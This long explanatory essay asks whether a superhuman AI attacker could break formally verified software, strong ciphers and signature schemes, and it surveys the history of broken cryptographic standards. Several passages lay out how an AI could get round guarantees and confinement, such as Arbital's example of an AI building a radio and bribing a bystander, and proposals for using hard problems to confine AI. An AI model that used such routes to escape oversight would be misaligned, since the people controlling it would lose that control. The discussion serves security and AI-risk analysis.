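# How far can a superhuman attacker get against well-designed secure systems?

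## What would it mean for a system to hold against any attacker?

Computer security aims to keep machines doing what their owners want while somebody else tries to make them do something different. Until recently that somebody was a person or a team of people, and engineers judged a defence by how long skilled people needed to get past it. Progress in artificial intelligence has raised the possibility of a superhuman attacker, an AI system that finds and exploits weaknesses better than the best human experts. Some people think the best defences, such as strong encryption or software with a mathematical proof of correctness, would stop that attacker just as they stop everyone else. Others think a clever enough attacker always gets in somehow.

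*Provably safe systems* (2023), a paper on using mathematical proof to control advanced AI, predicted that any artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with abilities across the whole range of human intellectual work) would be at least as good as the best human hackers at hacking systems and breaking codes. The dispute is over how much being better than those hackers would help an attacker.

### A server with a secret

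For example, a company might have a server that holds one secret key, a random 256-bit number, for signing its software updates. The server receives a file, combines it with the key and returns a signature, which customers' machines check before they install anything. Anyone who learns the key can pass off malicious software as the company's.

Whether the server is secure depends on what the attacker can do. Security engineers write this down as a threat model, a statement of what they assume an attacker can see, touch and do. Suppose that the attacker here knows the whole design, can send the server any message over the network and can read every reply, but cannot touch the machine and has no accomplice in the company. *Provably safe systems* also counts the harm in question, and the surrounding system that makes it possible, as part of modelling an adversary. The harm has to be defined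 carefully, because keeping the key secret does not protect the company if an attacker can get the server to sign any file.

For the key to stay safe, the signing program, the compiler that translated it into machine code, the processor and the memory chips all have to work correctly. Together they make up the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. Designers try to keep it small because a flaw anywhere in it can void the guarantee.

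The kernel, the core of the operating system, separates the server's programs from each other and from the hardware. One of those programs reads files that arrive from outside, and code that does this tends to have bugs. If an attacker takes over the file reader, the kernel still keeps it out of the memory where the signing program holds the key. If the kernel has a bug too, that separation may fail.

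Testing can't show the company that the kernel has no such bug, because it covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Formal verification covers all inputs. It is a machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification, which is a precise statement of what the program is supposed to do. Heiser (2026) describes seL4, a small kernel, as the first operating-system kernel with such a proof of its implementation, with the qualifier "subject to assumptions". One assumption is that the specification is right. In a reader discussion at LWN (2026), a news site for Linux developers, one commenter pointed out that specifications can have bugs, and so can the programs that check the proofs. For example, if the signing server's specification forbids the key to leave memory but has no rule about who may request a signature, the server could sign for anybody and still have a flawless proof.

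A specification may also leave out how long a computation takes. Suppose the signing program works through the key one bit at a time and performs an extra multiplication whenever the bit is a 1. Keys with more 1s then take slightly longer, so an attacker who times the replies precisely enough learns something about the key, even if every reply is correct. A leak that comes from how a computation runs is called a side channel. Other side channels include the computation's power use and the traces it leaves in the processor's cache.

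Finally, the company could unplug the cable. This would create an air gap, meaning that the computer has no network connection to the outside. It would cut the connection that the attacker described above used to send messages and read replies, which was all that attacker could do. But the updates still need signatures, so an employee now has to carry files in and signatures out on a memory stick, and both the employee and the stick are now part of the system.

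### The claim and the counterclaim

The strong form of the claim is that some well-designed systems hold against any attacker who stays within the threat model, however intelligent. Some proponents go further and argue that defenders will eventually win, once they have proved enough of their software correct.

The intuition that a system could hold against any attacker comes from games. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an encyclopedia-style entry on when people can foresee every option open to a smarter agent, notes that a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. Extra intelligence doesn't help because the game has no better strategies left to find. *The Power of Intelligence*, an investigation of whether there are limits to what intelligence can do, gives tic-tac-toe as an example of a task that people already do almost perfectly. It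 adds that unbounded thinking ability does not imply unbounded skill in dealing with the world.

Intelligence also seems not to help an attacker guess the server's key, because a random number is equally hard for anyone to guess. There are 2^256 possible keys, roughly 10^77. A machine that tries a billion billion keys a second would need about 10^51 years to get through half of them. But the attacker may know a better method than guessing. The strong claim has to rule that out, and the number of possible keys isn't enough to do so.

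The weak form of the claim allows that an attack may exist but holds that it requires more resources than any realistic attacker has. If C is the money, computing power and time that the easiest attack requires, and B is the most that any attacker could bring, the weak claim is that C is greater than B. A superhuman attacker might lower C by finding an easier attack and raise B by gathering more resources. But intelligence does not reduce every requirement equally. It makes flaws easier to find, but it does not reduce the electricity needed for an attack that consists only of trying keys.

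The counterclaim also has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, every system anyone builds has some way in, and a sufficiently intelligent attacker will find it. In the weak form, the systems people actually build and run have a way in that a superhuman attacker has the resources to exploit. The weak form could be true even if an impregnable server is possible.

The two strong forms contradict each other, but a person can consistently believe the strong claim about a server that a careful team could build and the weak counterclaim about nearly every server now running. A fair amount of the public argument is between people who each stress one of these beliefs.

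### Four ways to defeat a guarantee

A security guarantee rules out a particular harm if certain assumptions about the mathematics, the machine and the attacker hold. An attacker can win without finding a flaw in that logic, either by making one of the assumptions false or by doing the same damage somewhere the guarantee doesn't cover.

One way is to refute the mathematical assumption. The server's signatures are safe only if some calculation, such as working out the secret key from public signatures, takes more computation than anyone can perform. An attacker who discovers a fast method for that calculation can get the key from anywhere, without touching the server. The same method works against every other server that uses the scheme with keys of that size. Superior intelligence would help an attacker most on this route, but this is also where defenders have most deliberately tried to leave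 no weakness to discover.

The attacker can also exploit a difference between the model and the built system. In the timing leak, the proof treated signing as a single step, but on the real machine that step took time. Another example is Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads one row of memory cells so rapidly that bits flip in the next row, which no program is supposed to be able to do. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents is still mathematically valid, but it doesn't describe a machine on which this attack works.

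An attacker can also go around the protected part. In *Formally Verified Code*, a security news programme recorded in April 2026, Bowne and Spindler discussed lean-zip, a data-compression program with a machine-checked proof of correctness that AI agents had produced. Somebody then used the AI model Claude to fuzz it, which means feeding a program many odd inputs to see what breaks. The fuzzing found two bugs in 105 million runs, both in code that the proof did not cover. The proof held for the code it covered, but anyone running the program still had the bugs. On the signing server, the unprotected part might be the backup disk or the web page where administrators reset their passwords.

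The last way is to change the threat model, by gaining physical access or an insider. The company assumed an attacker who could only send messages. An attacker who bribes the employee with the memory stick, or gets a technician into the machine room, hasn't refuted the proof, because the proof doesn't cover those attacks. Arbital qualifies its tic-tac-toe example in the same way. The perfect player can only draw as long as it cannot modulate some transistors into a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face. Cases like this are much of what makes the strong counterclaim persuasive. They show that confinement has to be established separately from the proof about the game, not that it is impossible.

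### Two arguments about unhackable systems

In a discussion on the forum LessWrong about how much cybersecurity reduces AI risk, the computer scientist who opened the thread argued that an AGI would gain power largely by breaking into other systems, and that people could do something about this because unhackable systems are very possible. The post cited three products as evidence, including seL4. In this view, vulnerabilities come from broken assumptions or coding mistakes rather than from nature, so "someone has to put them there". This is probably the best statement of the case for unhackable systems, because it makes security a finite job of avoiding mistakes, which can be finished, rather than a contest of wits.

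The post included the caveat that none of the three products gives any guarantee against hardware attacks such as Rowhammer. Its next question was how much safer the world would be if engineers had fixed the important software and replaced the old software.

A respondent with about 25 years of hands-on security work supported formal methods but thought that "unhackable" greatly oversold them, mostly because of what surrounds the proof. Old systems stay in service for decades, administrators set things up badly, and credentials sit in unprotected files. Configuration will probably lie outside what anyone proves, at least at first. An attacker picks the weakest target that serves its purpose, so it will go around the proven part wherever an old machine or a bad setting allows. In the respondent's experience, a competent team of penetration testers (people hired to break in), given reasonable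 time and no artificial rules, almost always reaches whatever goal the client sets. This is one practitioner's testimony, and it concerns ordinary corporate networks rather than purpose-built signing servers, but ordinary networks are the right place to test the weak counterclaim.

The original poster replied with defence in depth, the practice of putting several barriers in a row so that an intruder who gets past one still faces the rest. The respondent distinguished two versions and thought both would do badly. The first uses barriers to slow an intruder down, which works only if the intruder needs human amounts of time at each stage, so an attacker that is merely faster than people undermines it. In the second, the barriers back each other up. That requires at least one barrier to have no bug the intruder can find, which is less likely when the attacker is better than people at finding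 bugs.

They disagreed more about who would pay for proofs than about whether proofs work. The respondent guessed that a company that took security seriously enough to make a real difference would need at least twice as much time and money to release a product, and that a less careful rival would dominate the market by then. Another participant expected AI to make proofs cheaper before AGI arrived. The AI-written proof of lean-zip gives that view some support, though a compression library is much simpler than a company's whole network.

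The same questions came up in August 2023, when George Hotz, a programmer who made his name by hacking consumer devices, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Most of the debate was about other things. The next day, in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hotz, writing as geohot (2023), treated it as common ground that an artificial superintelligence would not crack the keys of AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data. He argued from this that many other kinds of search would also stay hard for it, such as designing microscopic diamond robots at the first attempt.

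Generalizing from AES to other systems is the weak step in the argument, because nobody designed the world's software so that searching it for bugs would be hopeless. AES was developed with that kind of goal. Cryptographers meant it to withstand any search for the key, and then spent years attacking it to see whether they had succeeded.

Hotz did not think so either. He and Yudkowsky disagreed over whether AIs would write their programs in formal languages such as Coq and Lean, which let a programmer prove things about the code. Hotz thought that people avoid these languages because it is harder to find a working program in them, and that machines would have the same difficulty. He expected AI programmers to overtake him and still write bugs, because anyone who took the time to write none would fall behind competitors. As he put it, "If you are writing 0 bugs, you are coding too slowly".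 So Hotz, who was calmer about superintelligence than Yudkowsky, held the strong claim about the cipher and something close to the weak counterclaim about the software around it.

Yudkowsky did not claim that a superintelligence could do anything. When Hotz objected that the AI he described sounded like a god, Yudkowsky answered that a god would violate physics. He thought what mattered was a large enough gap in ability, and gave the example that no group of humans could beat the chess program Stockfish 15, even with unlimited practice. Chess and tic-tac-toe both have fixed rules and complete information, but greater skill wins every time in chess and wins nothing in tic-tac-toe, so someone who knows only that a system has strict rules cannot tell which game it resembles.

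One commenter on the debate proposed a test in which AIs would translate software, module by module, into formal definitions that people inspect. A captive superintelligence would then get the source code and the compiler and try to break in. If the work is good, knowing the full design should not help it. Others replied that hardware is messier than any abstraction of it, and that an attacker shut out of the software would turn to physical means. As Arbital puts it, "every game and every computer is embedded into the extremely complicated real world". The test would measure how well the software resists attack, but not how much of the world around the server must also be secured.

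## Which limits are proved, and which are only conjectured?

The one-time pad, which encrypts a message with a random key of the same length, is provably secure even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Cryptographers call this information-theoretic security. Nearly everything else in use, including the signatures from the company's server, has only computational security, which holds as long as some mathematical problem takes too much computing power to solve.

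### Encryption that no computer can break

Suppose a bank wants to send its trader the word SELL. The two share a secret key of four random numbers between 0 and 25, say 5, 20, 9 and 2. The bank moves each letter forward in the alphabet by the matching number, going back to A after Z, and sends XYUN. The trader moves the letters back by the same numbers.

An attacker who intercepts XYUN can try all 26^4 = 456,976 keys. The right one gives SELL, but the key 16, 10, 9, 10 gives HOLD, and every other four-letter string also has a key that produces it. The attacker can't tell which key is right, because the bank chose it at random and every key is equally likely.

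Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved this in the 1940s. For any message m and any encrypted text c, exactly one key turns m into c. The chance of seeing c is therefore 1 in 456,976 whatever the message was, so seeing it doesn't change the probability of any message, and P(m | c) = P(m). An attacker who thought SELL was 70% likely before seeing c should still think so afterwards.

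The proof requires a key that is random, secret, at least as long as the message and never reused. If the bank encrypts two messages with the same key, an attacker can subtract one encrypted text from the other. The key cancels out, leaving the difference between the messages, which is often enough to work out both. Soviet intelligence made this mistake in the 1940s by issuing duplicate pages of key, and American codebreakers read part of its traffic. Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages. Encrypting a terabyte this way means first delivering a terabyte of key by some other safe route, so hardly anyone uses the method.

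The pad doesn't prevent tampering either. An attacker who doesn't know the key but guesses that XYUN means SELL can shift its letters so that the trader reads HOLD. Information-theoretic authentication solves this. The bank and the trader share two more random numbers, a and b, both smaller than a large prime p. The bank writes its message as a number m, also smaller than p, and attaches a tag, which is the remainder when am + b is divided by p. After an attacker sees one message and its tag, p pairs of a and b are still equally likely, and each pair gives a different tag for any other message. A forgery therefore succeeds with probability 1/p, as long as the bank uses a new pair for each message.

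The signing server can't use this method, because its customers need to check signatures, and anyone who knows a and b can forge tags as well as check them. The customers have to use public information instead, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could try signatures until one passed. The server's security therefore depends on how much computing the attacker can do.

### The cost of trying every key

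In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At about room temperature (300 K), that is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. A counter that steps through 2^128 values and erases one bit at each step therefore needs about 10^18 joules (roughly 270 terawatt-hours), about as much electricity as the United Kingdom uses in a year. Stepping through 2^256 values would take the Sun's entire output for about 3 × 10^22 years, or two trillion times the age of the universe.

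These figures cover only the counting. Testing a key also requires running the cipher, which takes far more energy. If each test took a billionth of a joule, which would be reasonably efficient for present hardware, searching 2^128 keys would take as much energy as the Sun emits in fifteen minutes.

An attacker could also get below the figures in two ways. Landauer's bound applies to erasing information, so a reversible computer, which erases nothing, could in principle avoid it. A quantum computer could use Grover's algorithm, which finds one key among N in about √N steps. This halves the effective key length, so a 128-bit key would take about 2^64 steps and a 256-bit key about 2^128. The steps have to run one after another, and dividing the search among a million quantum computers would make it only a thousand times faster. Researchers have proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially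 better if it can only test keys.

But an attacker can also look for weaknesses in the cipher itself, because the designs of modern ciphers are public. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has about 2^88 possible keys, too many for almost anyone to search. Puzzle solvers still break it by hand, because the most common symbol in a long English text probably stands for E. The energy calculation is correct for this cipher too, but it only limits attackers who try to find the key by testing every possibility.

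### What a proof of security would need

In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) proposed a module that checks every command from an AI system before it reaches, for example, a car's brakes. Digital signatures protect the module and its rules from alteration. They assumed an adversary of "infinite intelligence" that knows the full design and source code and can compute the best attack. They claimed that even this adversary could break the cryptography only by trying every key. They estimated that this would take about 6 × 10^47 years for a 256-bit key, using one 128-core processor for every person on Earth.

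The estimate is fine, but the claim is false for factoring, discrete logarithms and elliptic curves, the paper's own examples of hard problems. Known methods solve each one faster than exhaustive search. For a typical 256-bit elliptic-curve key, a method from the 1970s needs about 2^128 steps rather than 2^256. A large quantum computer would solve all three problems efficiently.

Wang and colleagues assume that the keys don't leak, that hardware attacks are out of scope, and that the hardness assumptions hold. The last condition assumes most of what they are arguing for. An adversary that can compute the best attack will by definition find any shortcut that exists, so a cipher can resist it only if there is no shortcut. Nobody has proved that for any practical cipher.

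Such a proof would have to cover every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. In 2025 a journal published a claimed proof that SAT, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true, requires something close to exhaustive search. Allender and Williams replied in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* (2025) that the argument fell far short of a proof because it made an unwarranted assumption about all possible SAT algorithms.

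The best-known open question is whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n^2 or n^3. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Finding a cipher's key is an NP problem, since anyone with a message and its encryption can quickly test a proposed key. If P equals NP, some algorithm can find keys in polynomial time. An algorithm that took n^100 steps would still be useless, so the effect on cryptography would depend on how efficient the algorithm was, as *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) points out.

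Most researchers expect P and NP to differ, but a proof of that would not show that any cipher is safe. It would show that every fast algorithm for the hardest problems in NP fails on some inputs. Cryptography needs average-case hardness, meaning that a randomly chosen key is almost always hard to find. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published an encryption scheme based on the knapsack problem, which involves finding items that add up to a given weight. The general problem is as hard as any in NP, but the scheme used knapsacks with a hidden pattern so that the intended recipient could solve them. Four years later Adi Shamir broke the scheme by exploiting that pattern, and his attack works even if P and NP differ.

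Some lattice problems, which underlie several newer encryption schemes, improve on the knapsack scheme in this respect. A reader's comment on *Why Can't We Break Cryptography?* (2025), a post on the theory blog Computational Complexity, cited Miklós Ajtai's proof that random cases of certain lattice problems are as hard as the worst cases of related ones. But the hardness of those worst cases is still a conjecture. The post itself called it "a big mystery" that cryptography had held up while computers got so good at other problems. It tentatively suggested that machine learning works by finding structure in data, and that designers make encryption look random so that there is no structure to find.

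In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (Pebblebed), Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, argued that people should ask which problems are hard rather than what a superintelligence could do. Complexity theory classifies problems by the best possible algorithm, so its limits apply to any solver, however clever. Adams suggested using hard problems to confine AI systems, as cryptographers do to confine attackers. He conceded that P versus NP is unsolved, but called this gap an "angstrom-diameter pinhole".

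Adams is right that hardness is the better concept, since it explains how a limit could apply to every attacker. But he treats it as more settled than it is. The theorems he relies on mostly show that a fast method for one problem would give a fast method for the rest. They don't show that no fast method exists. His examples, including the knapsack problem, are also NP-complete, and NP-completeness concerns only the worst case. Shamir broke the knapsack encryption scheme even though it was based on an NP-complete problem.

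### The exponential time hypothesis

In October 2026 two AI companies claimed to have disproved a well-known conjecture about the hardness of 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) describes 3-SAT using n on/off switches and a list of rules that each mention at most three switches. For example, a rule might require that switch 4 is on or switch 7 is off. The task is to find a setting of the switches that obeys every rule. With 100 switches there are about 10^30 settings to try.

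The exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is the conjecture that 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ greater than zero. ETH allows the long-known algorithms that take about 1.31^n steps, because the exponent still grows in proportion to n. News reports often overstated ETH as the belief that computers have to try nearly every answer.

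OpenAI announced on 26 October that an internal model had found an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than that. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the model found the proof on 16 October. Anthropic announced a nearly identical result a few hours after OpenAI, and Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* dates that discovery to 16 October too. Both algorithms run in time 2^O(n log log n/√log n) and count all the valid settings, which is at least as hard as finding one. As n grows, the exponent divided by n shrinks towards zero, though extremely slowly. If the proofs are right, no fixed δ works and ETH is false.

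One of OpenAI's methods changes the rules until the puzzle splits into smaller ones. Dias and Lima illustrate it with three switches and two rules, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3". Five of the eight settings obey both. The rules share switch 2, so one can't count the settings for each rule separately and multiply. The method replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend, (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3. The count then becomes the formula 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second rule mentions only switch 3, so the puzzle splits, and multiplying the two smaller counts gives 3 × 1 = 3. The slope there is −2, so following the line back to T = 0 gives 5, the answer to the original puzzle. For large puzzles the line becomes a complicated curve, and most of the proof is about limiting the computation needed to reconstruct it.

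This does not settle P versus NP, because the running time is still far above any polynomial. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) accepts the refutation and proposes falling back on a weaker hypothesis from 1990. That hypothesis rules out algorithms that take 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99, and the new algorithms are slower than that. The paper also shows that many results that relied on ETH still hold, with slightly weaker bounds.

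Both companies also published machine-checked versions of their proofs in Lean. Root.cz, a Czech technology site, reported that OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, but one that still refutes ETH. A successful check makes a hidden mistake in the reasoning very unlikely, but it can't show that the formal statement matches ETH, with the right definitions of the problem and of running time. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) noted that people still have to check this, just as they have to check the specification of a verified kernel.

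Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT, a long-standing sceptic about ETH, are helping to organize an independent review. They wrote that their participation should not count as certification, and they asked OpenAI for all its raw data. Enter.co reports that OpenAI agreed to publish it. ShiftDelete's *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reports that the reviewers had not given a verdict as of 7 November. The refutation will probably stand, because rival companies have produced two similar results, each with a machine-checked proof, but it remains a claim until the review is finished.

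Even if the result stands, it doesn't directly break any cipher, because the speed-up appears only for absurdly large puzzles. Assuming OpenAI's proof is correct, Dias and Lima traced its constants for puzzles with a limited number of rules per switch. The proof guarantees an advantage over trying every setting only when the number of switches and rules together has more than a billion binary digits, and no computer could write down such a puzzle. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, did a similar calculation for Anthropic's algorithm, working with Anthropic's Claude models. In the easier case of one rule per switch, the algorithm's proved bound beat the best older methods only above 2^33858 rules. Improvements lowered this to about 2^420, still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, Majdoddin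 proved under a simplified cost model that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can gain anything below about 2^6000 switches.

Attacking a cipher through 3-SAT is also indirect. Writing AES as a list of such rules takes many more switches than the key has bits, because the intermediate steps of the encryption need switches too. If the list had n = 50,000 switches, a 3-SAT algorithm would have to take fewer than 2^(n/390) steps to beat trying all 2^128 keys. Nobody based the security of AES on ETH, which concerns the hardest puzzles rather than the ones that a random key produces.

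Impagliazzo told AFP, in an interview carried by The Standard, that the result is not a security threat but that future extensions might require stronger encryption. In the French version, Boursorama's *L'hypothèse de leur vie renversée par une IA ?*, he added that later work could let people read data protected years ago. According to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, undisclosed findings from both companies prompted official warnings in December. Outsiders can't yet judge those findings.

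The episode weakens one common argument for the strong claim, that a problem must be hard because experts have failed to solve it for decades. ETH had gone unrefuted for 27 years when two AI models apparently refuted it on the same day. Their results didn't reduce the computation needed for any known attack, so they are better evidence that AI can find algorithms people missed than that an undiscovered algorithm could break any particular cipher.

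## How often have standardized ciphers and signatures been broken?

Nobody can prove that AES or the server's signature scheme has no shortcut, so people trust them largely because attempts to break them have failed. The record of attempts to break standardized schemes goes back about fifty years. The table below covers attacks that people found before AI systems began looking for them. DES, RC4 and AES are ciphers, and RSA is a scheme for both encryption and signatures. MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-2 are hash functions, which condense a file of any length into a short fingerprint.

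| Scheme | Year of standard | First published weakness | Practical break | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1977 | 1977 (key length), 1992 (mathematical) | 1997–98 | 56-bit key too short |
| RSA | 1978 (publication) | 1980s | 1994 (426-bit key), 1999 (512-bit), 2009 (768-bit) | Better factoring methods and faster computers |
| MD5 | 1992 | 1993 | 2004 | Two files can share a fingerprint |
| SHA-1 | 1995 | 2005 | 2017 | Two files can share a fingerprint |
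| RC4 | 1997 (in Wi-Fi) | 1995 | 2001 (Wi-Fi), 2013–15 (web) | Output not random enough |
| AES | 2001 | 2011 | None | Tiny saving over trying every key |
| SHA-2 | 2002 | None on the full version | None | |

These are dates of publication, and some attacks were known in secret earlier. IBM's designers understood the main mathematical attack on DES in 1974, sixteen years before outsiders published it, and quietly strengthened the cipher against it. The spy program Flame, discovered in 2012, spread with a forged Microsoft signature. *The first collision for full SHA-1* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues) describes how researchers traced the forgery to a then-secret attack on MD5. In *Finding collisions for SHA-1*, Karpman (2018) called his team's SHA-1 result the first, but put a question mark after the word "public".

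### DES and the length of the key

DES has 2^56 possible keys, or about 7 × 10^16. In 1977 the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine with a million chips could search them all in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a smaller machine for under $250,000. It tested about 90 billion keys a second, enough to search them all in nine days, and found the key in a public contest after 56 hours.

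Better mathematics contributed little. Trying every key was easier than using the best method from the early 1990s, which needed 2^43 messages and their encryptions under the same key, about 140 terabytes of data.

According to its own declassified history, the US National Security Agency (NSA) asked IBM to cut the DES key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. *NSA's influence on cryptographic standards* (Bernstein, 2022) calls this a decision to sabotage DES.

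Designers can foresee this kind of failure and easily prevent it with longer keys, because each extra bit doubles the search. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, the 72 bits that a 128-bit key adds to a 56-bit key delay an affordable search by 144 years. An attacker's intelligence doesn't change that calculation unless it also brings in money or better chips.

RSA keys have also become easier to break because factoring methods improved. In 1977 RSA's inventors published a message encrypted with a 426-bit key, and one of them estimated that breaking it would take 40 quadrillion years with the factoring methods of the time. Volunteers broke it in 1994, after eight months of work.

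### The decline of SHA-1

In practice, the company's server signs a file's fingerprint rather than the file itself. Suppose an attacker makes two files with the same fingerprint, one harmless and one malicious. If the company signs the harmless file, the signature is also valid for the malicious one. Cryptographers call two files with the same fingerprint a collision.

SHA-1 produces 160-bit fingerprints. An attacker without a shortcut needs about 2^80 files to find two with the same fingerprint, because that many files make about 2^159 pairs and each pair has one chance in 2^160 of matching. In 2005 a team led by Xiaoyun Wang published a method that needed only about 2^69 computations. SHA-1 mixes each block of a file in 80 steps. The method introduces a small difference between two files and chooses the surrounding data so that later steps cancel it.

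Nobody could carry out 2^69 computations at the time, but the estimated number needed kept falling. The cryptographer Marc Stevens lowered it to 2^61 in 2013. In 2015 he and others found a collision in SHA-1's inner function, an easier target, and projected that renting computers for a full collision would cost between $75,000 and $120,000. Stevens and colleagues produced the first public collision in January 2017, using the equivalent of 2^63.1 computations. This was more than the 2013 estimate, which had left out the inefficiency of graphics processors and of running a job across several data centres.

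Leurent and Peyrin, in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, then reduced the work to 2^61.2, or about $11,000, compared with their estimate of 2^64.7 for the 2017 attack. They also carried out a more dangerous attack, in which the attacker chooses how both files begin. The work this required had fallen from 2^77.1 in 2013 to 2^67.1 in 2019, and they reduced it to 2^63.4, or about $45,000. They used this attack to make two identity certificates, one for a victim and one for an attacker, such that an endorsement of the attacker's certificate was also valid for the victim's. They forecast that the price would reach about $10,000 by 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *New 'Shambles' Attack Against SHA-1 Shows It’s Finally Time to Ditch It*.

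The computation needed to find a SHA-1 collision fell by a factor of about half a million in fifteen years. The first theoretical attack gave defenders twelve years' warning before the first collision. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) deprecated SHA-1 in 2011, but a lot of software still relied on it in 2017.

MD5 was broken with less warning. Researchers found flaws in its inner function in 1993, but collisions for the whole function came suddenly in 2004. According to a comparison by Stevens, Karpman and colleagues, a smartphone can find an MD5 collision in 30 seconds.

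### The security margin of AES

Cryptographers practise by attacking weakened versions of a primitive. The security margin is the gap between the strongest version anyone has attacked and the version in use. For example, finding a collision in SHA-1 took 2^35 computations when researchers cut the function to 64 steps and 2^57.7 when they cut it to 75. The work roughly quadrupled with each extra step, so the last few steps provided most of the protection.

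AES with a 128-bit key encrypts a message in ten rounds. Apart from slight improvements on trying every key, the best attacks people have found reach seven rounds, as they did in 2000, when NIST chose the cipher. The seven-round attack then needed the encryptions of nearly all possible messages. Later versions need about 2^105 chosen messages, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says*. A machine encrypting a trillion messages a second would take more than a trillion years to supply that many. The article also reports that Anthropic's Claude has since sped up the seven-round attack.

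The 2011 weakness in the table is the biclique attack by Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger, which applies to all ten rounds. It still goes through every key, but it sorts the keys into groups that share part of the calculation and does the shared part only once per group. This reduces the work from 2^128 to about 2^126.1, nearly a factor of four. A search that would have used fifteen minutes of the Sun's output would now use about four minutes. Cryptographers count this as a theoretical break because it takes less work than exhaustive search, but it doesn't help anyone read a message.

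SHA-2 has a larger margin by this measure. In 2024 researchers found a collision for its most common version, SHA-256, reduced to 31 of its 64 steps. Designers could make such margins larger by adding steps, but this would slow the primitive down. Bernstein (2024) complains that SHA-3, a newer hash function, had to aim for a uselessly high level of security, which made it slower and delayed its adoption.

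### SIKE and other failed candidates

In 2017 NIST began evaluating public-key schemes meant to resist quantum computers. One candidate was SIKE, a way for two computers to agree on a secret key. It used elliptic curves, which are equations with a rule for adding two solutions to get a third, and isogenies, which are maps from one curve to another. In SIKE's smallest version, one computer starts at a public curve, follows a secret chain of 137 small isogenies and publishes the curve at the end. Finding the chain from the first and last curves seemed to take about 2^108 steps.

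The other user needs a little more information to arrive at the same key, so the first user also publishes where the chain sends two particular points. In July 2022, Castryck and Decru's *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* showed that this extra information reveals the secret in SIDH, the method underlying SIKE. Their attack uses a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997, long before anyone proposed SIDH. The theorem gives the conditions under which a surface made by gluing two curves together, then transformed step by step, splits into two curves again.

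The attacker guesses the first small part of the chain and uses it to set up the construction. Kani's theorem guarantees a split at the last step if the guess is right, and a split is extremely unlikely otherwise. The attacker can therefore confirm each part of the secret before moving to the next, as with a combination lock that clicks at every correct digit. The attack needs only about 300 tests, even though there are about 10^65 possible chains.

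The attack broke the smallest version of SIKE in 62 minutes on a single processor core and the largest in under 21 hours. Longer keys could not make SIKE secure, because the attack's running time grows only polynomially with key length. According to a later talk by Castryck and Decru, NIST had moved SIKE into the fourth round of its evaluation on 5 July, less than four weeks before the attack appeared.

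Schemes without the two extra points survived. Encryption Consulting lists SQIsign, a signature scheme that also uses isogenies, among NIST's remaining candidates. Newer versions of SQIsign themselves use Kani's theorem.

SIKE was one of several schemes to fall during or after expert review:

| Scheme | Progress before the break | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| SFLASH | Recommended by the European NESSIE project in 2003 | 2007: forged a signature in about a second |
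| WalnutDSA | NIST round 1 | 2018: forged a signature in under a second |
| LUOV | NIST round 2 | 2020: forged a signature in under 210 minutes |
| Rainbow | NIST round 3 finalist | 2022: found the secret key in 53 hours on a laptop |
| SIKE | NIST round 4 | 2022: found the secret key in 62 minutes on one core |

A Rainbow signature is a solution to a large set of quadratic equations. These are usually hard to solve, but the owner of the key knows a hidden layered structure that makes them easy. Ward Beullens of IBM found an attack that exploits these layers. IBM Research's *Breaking Rainbow takes a weekend on a laptop* says that NIST passed over the scheme because of this attack. Little harm followed, since SandboxAQ's *Recent Updates in PQC and Why We Should Learn to Love Cryptanalysis* names only one experimental network tool and one cryptocurrency that used Rainbow.

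Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, tracked all 69 original submissions to NIST. He counted a scheme as broken if a published attack on its smallest version required less computation than searching for a 128-bit AES key. By November 2023, 33 were broken, 20 of them by practical attacks. Of the 48 that survived the first round of public review, 12 were broken later, as were 10 of the 28 that NIST selected for the second round.

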